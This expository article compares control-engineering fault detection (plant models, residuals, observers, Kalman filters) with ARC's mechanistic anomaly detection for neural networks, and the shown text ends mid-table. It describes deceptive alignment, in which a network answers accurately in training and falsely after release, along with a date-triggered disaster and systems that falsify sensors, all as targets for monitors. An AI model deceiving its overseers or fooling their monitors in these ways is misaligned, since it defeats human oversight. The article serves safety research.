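# Heuristic explanations of neural networks compared with plant models in fault detection

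## The two methods and the proposed correspondence

Model-based fault detection is a control engineering technique for discovering that a machine has gone wrong. Engineers write equations that predict what the machine's sensors should read, run the equations alongside the machine, and raise an alarm when the readings and predictions differ too much. The technique dates from the early 1970s, and production cars use it today. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a similar proposal for neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from many numerical weights that a training process adjusts until the outputs fit the data. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the safety of advanced AI, described it in 2022. ARC would first explain why a network behaves well on trusted data. It would then check whether that explanation still accounts for what the network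 does on each new input, and flag the input if it does not.

### Fault detection with a plant model

Control engineers call the system they monitor, such as an engine, a water tank or an aircraft, the plant. In their Linköping University course text *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes*, Nyberg and Frisk (2020) show three kinds of influence on the plant. Control inputs are the commands, which the monitoring system knows. Faults are unpermitted changes in the plant, its actuators (the valves and motors that act on it) or its sensors. Examples are a leak, a stuck valve and a gauge that has begun to read low. Disturbances, such as a gust of wind against an aircraft, are also uncommanded, but they are harmless and should not raise an alarm.

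The simplest automatic monitor is a limit check, which raises an alarm when a reading leaves its normal range. Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, acknowledges that limit checks are simple and reliable. But they react late, either to a large sudden fault or to a small one that has been growing for a long time, and they usually give little clue to what has broken.

Model-based detection adds a plant model, a set of equations that predict the plant's measurements when nothing is wrong. The engineer forms a residual from the measurements and predictions, in the simplest case by subtracting one from the other. The residual stays near zero in normal operation and moves away from zero when there is a fault. *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026) also requires the residual to stay near zero regardless of disturbances, as long as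 there is no fault. Because sensors are noisy and the equations are approximate, a real residual is rarely exactly zero, so the engineer sets a threshold above which the alarm goes off.

Nyberg and Frisk present a simulation in which an actuator fault starts at 7 seconds, grows until 12 seconds and then disappears. Plots of the plant's input and output look nearly the same with and without the fault, so a person would have trouble detecting it from them. The residual, however, stays at zero in the healthy run and moves clearly away from zero in the faulty one.

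A simple example is a tank with a flow meter on the inlet pipe, another on the outlet pipe, and a level sensor. Water enters at 2.0 litres per second and leaves at 1.5. In the plant model, the gain in volume equals inflow minus outflow, multiplied by the time. The predicted gain over 10 seconds is therefore (2.0 − 1.5) × 10 = 5 litres, but the level sensor shows a gain of only 2 litres. The residual is measurement minus prediction, or 2 − 5 = −3 litres. The monitor raises an alarm because this is outside the threshold of 0.5 litres in either direction, which allows for sloshing water and small meter errors.

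A healthy tank cannot produce the three readings in this example together, although both flows are ordinary and a gain of 2 litres in ten seconds is within limits. The alarm does not identify the cause. A leak of 0.3 litres per second would produce exactly this residual, and so would an inlet meter that shows 2.0 litres per second when only 1.7 is flowing in, or a level sensor that has begun to read 3 litres low.

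The check works because there are two ways to find the gain in volume. The level sensor gives it directly, and the plant model gives it as the net flow from the flow meters multiplied by the time. Engineers call this analytical redundancy. Nyberg and Frisk define it as the case where the observations z determine a variable x in at least two different ways, x = f₁(z) and x = f₂(z), and proving the two expressions equal requires further equations of the model. Here x is the gain in volume, f₁ uses the level sensor, and f₂ uses the flow meters.

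The alternative is hardware redundancy, which here means adding a second level sensor. If two sensors disagree, there is a fault, and a third shows which one differs from the others. This is highly reliable, and Nyberg and Frisk think nothing can replace it in systems such as the inner control loops of an aircraft, which must detect a bad sensor and switch to a good one at once. But extra sensors cost money, take up room and add weight, and some parts, including the plant itself, have no duplicate. Analytical redundancy needs no extra hardware, but it does need an accurate model, and building one is likely to take up most of the design work.

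Car engines provide an everyday example. One sensor measures the flow of air into the engine, and two others measure the engine speed and the pressure in the intake manifold. A lookup table in the engine computer estimates the air flow from speed and pressure. When the measured flow differs significantly from the estimate, one of the three sensors is faulty or air is leaking between the flow sensor and the cylinders. According to Nyberg and Frisk, more than half of the software in an engine management system can be for diagnosis.

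The first research reports appeared at the start of the 1970s, when computers had become available to run alongside a process. Chemical plants and aerospace were among the earliest applications. Isermann traces one influential design to work by Beard in 1971 and Jones in 1973, a filter whose residual moves in a specific direction for each fault. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975), by Alan Willsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers methods ranging from filters of that kind to statistical tests on the difference between a filter's predictions and the measurements. Willsky also led a NASA project on aircraft whose control systems could detect their own failures. In the project's progress report, *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*, by Bueno, Chow and colleagues, describes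 a filter that assumes nothing has failed and a detector that searches a recent stretch of residuals for the signature of a failure, then estimates its type, size and time of onset. They tested this on a simplified simulation of an F-8 jet. By then the method had all its parts, namely a model of healthy behaviour, residuals and a threshold.

### The diamond in the vault

ARC explains its own proposal with a burglary. A diamond sits in a vault, several cameras point at it, and a neural network is very good at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. Someone who wants to protect the diamond could use the network to choose among plans, by picking a plan after which the diamond is still on camera. The trouble is that a plan that keeps the diamond safe and a plan that lets a thief tamper with the cameras can lead to the same predicted pictures. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection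 and ELK* asks how to tell the two apart. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a network to report what it has worked out internally but does not show in its output.)

The method starts with a trusted set of inputs on which people believe that the network behaves well and for the right reasons. In the diamond example, these are cases in which the diamond appears on camera, always because it is really there. ARC assumes that careful data preparation can supply such a set.

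On the trusted set, the network predicts millions of pixels that combine into images of a diamond. The images from different camera angles agree with one another, and the diamond keeps its shape and position from one frame to the next. ARC wants to explain this pattern using only the network's weights and the kind of inputs it receives, which it calls a mechanistic explanation. Such an explanation should exist because the weights alone determine what the network does once training is over. It would not rely on the fact that training fitted the network to a world in which diamonds stay put.

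Such an explanation would differ from one network to another. A simple network might represent the diamond as a basic object with stable properties. A more elaborate one might in effect simulate physics, so that the diamond's permanence follows from the behaviour of atoms and light. For the more elaborate network, ARC wants a heuristic explanation of why a diamond present now will probably be present a moment later, and does not expect a proof. A heuristic explanation is a formal but unproved account of how the weights and inputs produce a behaviour, and it can be revised when someone finds a further argument.

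The network then receives a new input and again predicts a picture with the diamond in place. ARC asks whether the diamond appears for the normal reason. Suppose the explanation from the trusted set is that the picture is stable because the cameras pick up light reflected from an unchanging arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the explanation no longer applies. If the thief rigs the cameras instead, the explanation fails at a different point, because the cameras are no longer picking up light from the diamond.

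ARC extends the case to a replica that matches the original atom for atom, and argues that the normal reason is missing even then. A diamond ordinarily keeps its structure because its atoms sit in a stable configuration that small jolts cannot disrupt. In the theft, an enormous jolt left the same configuration behind because somebody had planned it that way. ARC even suggests that if an action leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason, one might as well define that action as not stealing it.

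An input like the one the thief produces is a mechanistic anomaly, which means the network gives an acceptable-looking output through a different internal mechanism from the one it used on the trusted data.

ARC also wants to detect deceptive alignment, in which a network gives accurate answers during training because accuracy serves some further goal, then gives false ones after its release, when they serve that goal better. Tests on the trusted set would not reveal the problem, but ARC hopes that the false answers would come from a different mechanism, so that a monitor could flag them. The operators could then shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged input. ARC concedes that this may not be enough where even a short shutdown is dangerous, or where people cannot judge the flagged case.

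All of this was a research plan. ARC wrote that it did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation", and divided its work into three problems: defining explanations, using them to judge a new input, and finding them for real networks. It thought there was a good chance that the third would be impossible.

### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

Most anomaly detection flags things that look unusual. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, described the standard version to the interviewer Daniel Filan in July 2023, using the example of a factory that wants to catch bad widgets without knowing in advance what a bad one looks like. The factory measures several properties of every widget and sets aside any that fall more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more of them. The same method works for the inputs to a neural network. It summarises the training inputs, then flags any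 input that is far from them.

ARC looks for inputs that a network processes in an unusual way. These can include ordinary inputs and leave out very strange ones that the network processes as usual.

In two of Xu's examples, the input is an outlier because it includes a number higher than any seen in training, but only the second example is an anomaly of mechanism. In the first, a network that has learned to add receives two numbers larger than any in its training data. ARC does not want this input flagged if the network adds them with the same algorithm as before. In the second, a system checks the date before it acts, behaves well if the day is earlier than day 50, and does something disastrous otherwise. Training covers only the first 40 days. An explanation of the good behaviour in training has to include the step "this check always comes out true", and that step fails on day 50.

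ARC suggests a toy problem for the opposite case, in which an ordinary input leads to an output through an unusual mechanism. The problem is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, where small patterns called gliders travel diagonally. Two sensors on a 100 × 100 grid, at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75), report whether their cell is alive. A network learns to predict these reports from the starting grid and the gliders sent in from the edge. Whenever the second sensor in the training data fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled from one to the other. On a new input, two separate gliders happen to hit the two sensors 200 steps apart. Gliders entering from the edge and this pattern of reports are both familiar from training, so the test for a detector would be to notice that the pattern has a different cause.

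In Xu's view, checking the outcome directly is no substitute, because the harm might not show up in any measurement. A system capable of serious damage might also be able to falsify the readings of every sensor that would record it. The vault is a small-scale example, since the cameras show a diamond whether or not one is there.

### The correspondence

In machine learning, "model" usually means the network itself, while in control engineering it means the engineer's set of equations describing the plant. In this comparison, the network corresponds to the plant and the explanation to the equations.

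The monitored system is the network, and the monitor would examine how it computes camera images from an input. A second possible confusion is to treat the vault as the plant, because it is a physical place full of sensors, but the vault is only what the network makes predictions about.

The table joins two literatures: the terms on the left come from control engineering, those on the right from ARC's proposal.

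| Fault detection | In the tank | ARC's proposal | In the vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plant:** the physical system that engineers monitor | The tank with its pipes, flow meters and level sensor | **The running network** | The network as it computes camera images |
| **Plant model:** equations that predict the measurements when nothing is wrong | Gain in volume = (inflow − outflow) × time | **Heuristic explanation** of the network's behaviour on the trusted set | The picture is stable because the cameras pick up light from an unchanging arrangement of atoms |
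| **Residual:** a signal formed from measurement and prediction, near zero in normal operation | 2 L − 5 L = −3 L | **Explanation failure**, or explanation residual: the gap between what the network does on an input and what the explanation predicts for it | The network predicts a stable picture on an input where the arrangement of atoms changes |
| **Fault:** an unpermitted change in the plant, its actuators or its sensors | A leak, or a meter that reads wrongly | **Untrusted input:** a new input for which nobody has established that the network behaves well and for the right reasons, whether or not anything is wrong | A new plan for guarding the diamond, which may or may not end with a fake in its place |

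## The explanation in the place of the plant model

A plant model and a heuristic explanation both have to describe normal behaviour well enough for abnormal behaviour to stand out. An engineer writes equations for a machine whose exact laws cannot be known, whereas ARC wants to explain a network whose weights are all known.

### Equations for a plant

The standard linear plant model has two lines:

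x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

y(k) = Cx(k)

The index k counts time steps. The state x(k) lists the quantities the plant carries from one step to the next, such as volumes, temperatures or speeds. The input u(k) lists the commands and other known influences, and y(k) lists the sensor readings. A, B and C are matrices of fixed numbers. A sets how the state would develop without any input, B sets what the input adds to it, and C sets how the sensor readings depend on the state.

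For the tank described earlier, the state is a single number, the volume of water. With steps of 10 seconds, the next volume is the current volume plus 10 × (inflow − outflow). So A is 1, B is the pair (10, −10), and C is 1 if the level sensor reads in litres. These numbers come from physics, because water that enters the tank and does not leave must still be in it.

Physics often gives only the form of the equations. Suppose the tank has no meter on its outlet, and water leaves at a rate roughly proportional to the volume. If 1.5 litres per second leave when the tank holds 100 litres, it loses 15% of its contents in each 10-second step, and the model becomes x(k+1) = 0.85x(k) + 10u(k), where u is the inflow. The coefficient 0.85 depends on the width of the pipe and the state of the valve. Engineers find such coefficients by system identification, in which they record the healthy plant and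 choose the values that best fit the record. Suppose the tank goes from 100 to 105 litres in one step and from 120 to 122.4 in another, with an inflow of 2.0 litres per second both times. Subtracting the 20 litres of inflow leaves 85 of the original 100 litres in the first step and 102.4 of the original 120 in the second. The least-squares estimate of the coefficient is A = 0.852.

The record has to be free of faults. If a leak had been draining a further 0.3 litres per second at 100 litres, the first step would have given A = 0.82, and the monitor would have treated the leak as normal from then on. ARC's trusted set has to meet the same condition. Even a fault-free record gives only an approximation, because the outflow of a real tank follows the square root of the depth more closely than the depth itself. The fitted model is accurate near the levels the engineer recorded and less accurate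 further away.

### Estimates without proof

A heuristic explanation relies on the presumption of independence, a rule for calculating with incomplete knowledge by treating two parts of a calculation as unrelated until someone gives an argument that relates them. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC proposed this rule in 2022 as the basis for a formal theory of reasoning without proof.

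Mathematicians already reason this way. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating how many primes lie between e^N and e^N + 1000N when N is one billion. About one in a billion numbers of that size is prime, and the interval contains a thousand billion numbers, so a sensible estimate is 1,000. One can be quite confident that the true count is between 500 and 2,000, though proving it might require checking an impossibly large number of cases.

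A heuristic estimator would make such reasoning mechanical. It takes a precisely specified quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate, written G(Y | Π). In one example from the paper, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the estimator treats each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, averaging 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the next digit is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum. A proof is one kind of argument the estimator can use, but the estimator gives a usable answer long before the proofs are complete.

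Christiano and his co-authors want G to have several properties. Its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms. If an argument proves that Y is at least zero, its estimate of Y should not be negative. The estimator should also not be able to predict its own errors. Before it receives the proof about √101, its estimate of its later estimate should still be 90, because if the two differed, the current estimate should already have changed. In symbols, G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′) whenever Π′ is a subset of Π. Control engineers apply a similar test to plant models. If the residuals of a healthy plant follow a predictable pattern, the model is missing something that could improve its predictions.

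Nobody has built a general estimator that convincingly meets these demands. Christiano and colleagues tried requiring instead that errors average out over a known distribution of problems, but they ran into trouble when they combined several arguments about the same quantity. In one simple setting, finding the exact weights for a linear combination was computationally intractable. In another, the combined estimate could be negative for a quantity that cannot be negative. They conclude that the search for a reasonable G is still open. ARC has no general form to start from, whereas an engineer with a new plant can pick a form of equation from a textbook.

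### From one layer to the next

Simpler estimators exist for particular networks. A typical network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation written ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The result is the unit's activation. Covariance propagation calculates, layer by layer, the average of each activation, its variance, and its covariance with the others, without running the network on any input.

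An example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that vary independently, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. One unit calculates z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and another calculates z₂ = x₁. Each applies ReLU, and the output is the first activation minus the second. Both z₁ and z₂ have mean 0, their variances are 2 and 1, and their covariance is 1 because they share x₁. For a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, ReLU gives a mean of 0.399σ and a variance of 0.341σ². The activations therefore have means of 0.564 and 0.399 and variances of 0.682 and 0.341, and the estimated mean output is 0.165.

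Under the presumption of independence, the variance of the output is the sum of the two activations' variances, 0.682 + 0.341, or about 1.02. But the activations share an input, so they tend to rise together and partly cancel. A standard series gives their covariance. Its leading term is the covariance before ReLU multiplied by the share of the time that each unit is active, 1 × ½ × ½ = 0.25, and later terms bring the total to 0.309. Subtracting twice this from 1.02 leaves a variance of about 0.40, so one extra argument, that the units share an input, more than halves the estimate.

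For the next layer, covariance propagation treats the activations as jointly normal with these means and covariances. This is an approximation, since an activation after ReLU is never negative, and the errors can build up with depth. Cumulant propagation reduces them by also tracking higher-order statistics. Means and covariances are the first- and second-order cumulants, and cumulants of third order and above measure how far a distribution departs from the normal shape.

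Activation modelling replaces the normal distribution with a richer probability model of the activations. Such a model could represent that one unit is nearly always off and that another comes on whenever the first does. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) suggests using a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate data from a few hidden variables. The model has to be consistent from layer to layer, so that passing its distribution for layer 3 through the network's known weights gives roughly its distribution for layer 4. It also has to give a high probability to the behaviour being explained, which for the vault is a steady picture of a diamond. ARC would adjust the model's parameters by gradient descent, the same method of repeated small corrections that trains the network, and expects to have to do so while the network is still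 training.

Fitting a model in this way resembles system identification, except that ARC rules out inferring the outputs on untried inputs from the recorded ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the case of a network whose input is n bits. A crude argument leads to an estimate of 0 for its average output, yet the output is 1 on each of a hundred inputs that somebody tries. An engineer fitting a model to this record would conclude that the output is usually 1. ARC's estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, which counts the hundred known cases and leaves the estimate for all the others at 0 until there is an argument about the network's structure.

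ARC wants to explain the network from its weights because it does not trust the network. Training has adjusted the weights so that the network looks good on the inputs that people check, and possibly so that it deceives them. One ARC researcher, giving his own view in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), points out that nobody has optimised nature in this way. He would accept learning from samples what kinds of input the world supplies, provided that the explanation of the network comes from its weights. In control engineering terms, he would derive the model of the network from first principles and use identification only for the inputs.

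### The perfect copy

Since every weight is available, a perfect model of a network already exists, namely a second copy of it. No engineer has anything so accurate for a tank. Yet the copy is useless for detecting anomalies, as a toy network with three numerical inputs shows:

y = a + b + 10·ReLU(t − 1)

On trusted inputs, a is near 10, b is 0 and t is at most 1, so the last term is zero and the output equals a. Two untrusted inputs that also give an output of 10 are mechanistic anomalies. With a = 0, b = 10 and t = 0, the output comes from b. With a = 0, b = 0 and t = 2, it comes from the last term.

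A copy of the network performs the same arithmetic on the same a, b and t. Its prediction equals the network's output on every input, so the residual is always zero and no alarm goes off. The explanation "y equals a" fits the trusted data just as well, but predicts 0 for both anomalies. It can reveal them because it leaves out the two terms that the network never uses on trusted data.

A perfect model of the healthy tank would be ideal for detecting a leak. The leak changes the tank but not the equations, so the residual would consist entirely of the fault. The network, however, has the same weights on trusted and untrusted inputs. Anything unusual arrives with the input, which an exact copy of the network also receives, so the copy would produce the same output and leave no residual. The equivalent for the tank would be a model that includes the hole and takes its size as an input. A copy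 could still expose damage to the network itself, such as altered weights in the running version, but that is a different problem.

An explanation must therefore omit some of what the best available model includes, and it must omit the right parts. Accuracy on trusted data cannot determine what to omit, because the copy and "y equals a" are equally accurate there. A loose limit on size does not determine it either, and ARC accepts that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. ARC's aim in that work is to estimate a network's average output, and an explanation that omits nothing does no harm for that purpose.

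In its original proposal, ARC expected its explanations to include unwanted mechanisms. Even if nobody tampers with a camera in the trusted set, tampering may have a small probability under the distribution the set came from, and the best explanation of the behaviour would include it. ARC's remedy is to let the monitor use sub-explanations, which drop some of the mechanisms but still account for nearly all of the trusted behaviour. For the toy network, one sub-explanation keeps the term a and drops the others. The method depends on restricting the choice of parts, as when choosing terms from a sum. If a sub-explanation could instead pick out individual inputs and count them as good or bad, some sub-explanation would account for any given case. A large trained network has no ready-made list of parts like the terms of the toy network's sum.

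### Whether brevity leaves out the right things

Another way to get the omissions is to prefer short explanations. ARC's method for comparing explanations, surprise accounting, measures two things in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing on a side named in advance:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first part counts the free choices in the explanation, or the times something in it worked out by chance. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation.

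ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves use the same inputs and meet at a final gate. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations, although its wiring looks random.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times in four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
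| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With the last observation, one half of the circuit turns out to be the exact negation of the other. A statement or its negation is always true, so the output must be TRUE. The best explanation amounts to a proof in this case, but it does not have to in general. The explanation that mentions only the final OR gate removes more than half of the surprise, even though it does not prove anything.

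On the toy network, the method gives the desired answer under favourable conditions. Suppose there are 100 trusted inputs, a varies around 10 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the outputs are recorded to the nearest 0.01. The explanation "y is about 10" leaves about 5.4 bits of surprise per input, or 540 in total. "Y equals a" takes a few bits to state and leaves none. The full formula also leaves none, but its terms for b and t take extra bits to state, so the method chooses "y equals a", which correctly omits b and t.

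This depends on a varying across the trusted inputs. If a had been exactly 10 on every one, the explanation "y is always 10" would have been at least as good and shorter. A monitor using that explanation would miss both anomalies, because their output is 10, and would flag a harmless input with a = 12. System identification has the same weakness, because engineers cannot tell what each input does from a record in which the inputs hardly change. They therefore require inputs that vary enough, a condition called persistent excitation.

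Choosing the shortest explanation also does not distinguish a rare harmful mechanism from a rare harmless one. Suppose one trusted input in a thousand contains tampering that nobody noticed, and the output on it comes from b. Pointing out one exception in a thousand takes about 10 bits. In a set of a thousand inputs, a term for b may take more bits than it saves. In a set of a million, pointing out the thousand exceptions takes 10,000 bits or more, so the shortest total account includes b, and the monitor no longer detects the tampering.

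Sometimes the shortest explanation covers parts of the network that were never active on the trusted data. For example, a network might add up 1,000 inputs, of which only a scattered 400 are ever non-zero on trusted data. The rule "add everything" takes a few bits to state, while a list of the 400 takes nearly a thousand bits. ARC wants a general rule like this for Xu's adding network, whose new inputs are larger numbers than any in training, because it prevents a false alarm. But if only a thief would use the other 600 inputs, the rule covers those inputs too, and the theft raises no alarm.

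Memorised facts cause the opposite problem. ARC accepts a lookup table as an explanation when nothing shorter is available. But a table built from trusted data contains only the facts in that data, so a correct answer to a new question would have no explanation and would raise an alarm.

Surprise accounting discourages one kind of bad argument. Christiano and colleagues describe an argument about a long sum that calculates all the positive terms and none of the negative ones, which could make an estimate far too high. Counting every computation against an argument helps a search favour short arguments that explain the total over long ones that only calculate parts of it, but it does not stop the estimator from being misled.

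Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a different kind of explanation, a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for a behaviour. To test the hypothesis, the experimenter replaces the activations of the supposedly irrelevant parts with activations from other inputs and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. On the toy network's trusted data, the hypothesis that only a matters would pass, because exchanging values of b and t between trusted inputs never changes the output. ARC thought causal scrubbing might serve the same purpose in its plan, but expected similar difficulties.

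### Finding explanations for real networks

At least one small trained network has a heuristic explanation. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in current language models, to pick out the largest of several numbers, and proved lower bounds on its accuracy. Their shorter proofs gave looser bounds, because a proof must allow for the worst possible interaction between the network's parts, including interactions irrelevant to the task. ARC then produced a heuristic explanation that roughly followed one of the proofs but estimated the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates came much closer to the network's true accuracy. The result is encouraging, but the network was tiny, its task was simple, and the explanation drew on an analysis that people had already worked out.

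In 2025 ARC adopted a more measurable aim. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and taking the mean. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any type of network, a mechanistic estimator with a suitable explanation can be at least as accurate as sampling in the same computing time. ARC hopes to do much better than sampling when a network has a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to measure the joint probability, while someone who knew the events were independent could measure the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

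A first version of the principle had a loophole, since the explanation could just state the answer. ARC closed it by requiring good estimates across many randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC also wants explanations that an algorithm can find, preferably one that tracks the training and builds the explanation alongside it. If that took as long as the training, it would double the total computing time, which ARC considers a small increase. "Mechanistic" still has no formal definition.

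The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain layered networks of the kind described above. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the inputs are normally distributed. Using cumulant propagation, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and a high enough required accuracy, their best method reaches that accuracy faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and experiments with ReLU support the result. In networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

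The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually contain no such event. These comparisons measure computation in arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has yet optimised the code. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that compete with sampling on several other random problems, such as estimating the share of possible answers that satisfy a random logic puzzle.

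For anomaly detection, the limitation to random weights matters more than the speed. ARC notes that the explanation for a random network can be left empty, because there is no learned structure to describe. These successes show that an estimator can work without an explanation, but a monitor for the vault needs an explanation of something the network has learned. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training, so that the estimator tracks the unusual statistics that training makes important. ARC expects this to be much harder. In 2025 it reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training adjusts only the final set of weights. Wu and colleagues also leave open very deep networks, narrow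 networks, and inputs given as a set of real examples without a formula for their distribution.

David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, doubts that the approach will extend to capable systems. One version of ARC's plan would explain why a fast network agrees with a slower program that people trust. Matolcsi gives the example of a strong chess network and a search through every possible continuation, which often choose the same move. He cannot imagine how anyone would match the network's activations to parts of that search. He also points out that a system may consult a search engine or ask people for advice, so any explanation of its good answers would have to include facts about the outside world that its weights do not contain. His greatest worry was that nobody knew what the planned algorithms would look like.

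*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that criticisms like these came before much of what is now central to the agenda. ARC's best idea for describing learned structure is some form of compression, but the piece calls many of ARC's thoughts on the subject half-baked, because ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example. Anomaly detection is mostly a low priority for now. Its author writes that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he could not begin to describe how it would work.

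In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director distinguishes two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that if gradient descent can produce a network, it can also produce an explanation of that network. The director gives the second bet less than even odds, and puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. At present, the only way to learn how many problems a language model will solve in a batch of randomly generated mathematics problems is to run it on them.

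## Explanation failure in the place of the residual

If an engineer computes the residual just by running the plant model alongside the plant and subtracting, small errors build up. Suppose the inlet meter on the tank reads 0.01 litres per second too high. The model then adds 36 litres an hour that never entered the tank, and a monitor with a threshold of half a litre raises a false alarm after 50 seconds. Engineers avoid this by using the measurements to keep the prediction close to the plant, usually with an observer, a parity relation or a Kalman filter.

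### Residuals from a plant model

An observer is a running copy of the plant model with a correction after each measurement. If x̂(k) is the estimated state at step k, the observer is

x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k) + Kr(k), with r(k) = y(k) − Cx̂(k)

Here r(k) is the residual, and the gain K sets how much of it the engineer feeds back into the estimate. For the tank with no outlet meter, A is 0.85, B is 10 and C is 1. With a gain of 0.5, an error in the estimate shrinks at each step to 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35 of its size, so an initial error of 10 litres falls to about 0.4 litres after three steps. If the tank then springs a leak of 0.3 litres per second, or 3 litres per step, the residual goes to −3, then −4.05, then −4.42, and settles near −4.6. It does not return to zero because the leak keeps removing water that the model does not account for.

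A parity relation does without an estimated state. The engineer takes readings from several time steps and combines them so that the unknown state cancels. For the same tank, two readings are enough:

r(k) = y(k) − 0.85y(k−1) − 10u(k−1)

The leak makes this residual −3 at every step. Sheikhi and colleagues explain such residuals geometrically. The values of u(k−1), y(k−1) and y(k) that a healthy linear plant can produce together lie on a plane, and the residual is zero on the plane and non-zero off it. They also cite a classical result that a parity relation is equivalent to a deadbeat observer, an observer whose error reaches zero within a fixed number of steps. In the tank, that is the observer with a gain of 0.85.

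A Kalman filter has the same form as the observer, but its gain comes from a calculation of how noisy the plant and the sensors are:

K = APCᵀ(CPCᵀ + R)⁻¹

P is the variance of the error in the predicted state, which the filter also calculates, and R is the variance of the sensor noise. If R is small, the sensor is reliable and the gain is large. Suppose the tank's volume changes unpredictably with a variance of 1 litre² per step, and the level sensor's noise has the same variance. Then P settles at 1.42 and the gain at 0.50. The residual has a standard deviation of 1.56 litres in a healthy tank, and the leak moves its average to −4.6 litres, about three standard deviations from zero. With the same noise, the parity relation has a standard deviation of 1.65 litres, and the leak moves its average by only 1.8 standard deviations.

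All three methods aim at a residual that responds only to faults. For a plant without noise, Sheikhi and colleagues state this as two exact conditions: whatever the command and the disturbance, the residual must be zero when there is no fault and nonzero when there is one. They treat noise separately from disturbances. A disturbance typically acts on the plant in only a few ways but has a large effect, so the engineer tries to remove that effect from the residual. Noise enters in many places with a limited effect, and the engineer can only allow for it.

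Removing a disturbance from the residual takes extra measurements. If the tank is open to the sky, rain adds water that no meter records. With a single tank, the residual contains the rain minus the leak, so heavy rain can hide a leak. If an identical open tank stands beside it, both receive the same rain, and the difference between their residuals contains no rain. This difference still responds to a leak in either tank, but not to leaks of the same rate in both, because subtraction removes any fault that affects the two residuals in the same way as the disturbance.

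### Estimated loss minus actual loss

The closest counterpart in ARC's work is a test that Christiano and colleagues describe for a network M with a loss function L. The loss L(x, M(x)) measures how bad the network's output is on input x. Training has made this loss small on average over the trusted inputs, whose distribution is D.

The test begins with a search for a set of arguments Π that makes this estimate low:

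G(E[L(x, M(x))] | Π), with x drawn from D

Without any arguments, the estimator G should treat M like a network with random weights, which would have a high loss. A low estimate therefore means that Π explains why the network does well. Then a new input x* arrives, and the network's actual loss on it is low too. The monitor computes

G(L(x*, M(x*)) | Π)

which estimates the loss on x* using only the reasons that explain good performance on trusted data. If the estimate is low, those reasons also cover x*. If it is high, the network has done well on x* for some other reason, and the monitor flags the input. Written as a residual, the test is

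r(x*) = G(L(x*, M(x*)) | Π) − L(x*, M(x*))

or estimated loss minus actual loss.

The toy network from the previous section, y = a + b + 10·ReLU(t − 1), has the explanation "y equals a". With the loss (y − 10)², an output of 10 is ideal. On the tampering input a = 0, b = 0 and t = 2, the output is 10, as usual, so a monitor that checks only the output does not detect the tampering. The actual loss is 0, but the explanation predicts an output of 0 and hence a loss of 100, so the residual is 100 − 0 = 100.

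| Input (a, b, t) | Output | Output predicted from a | Actual loss | Estimated loss | Residual |
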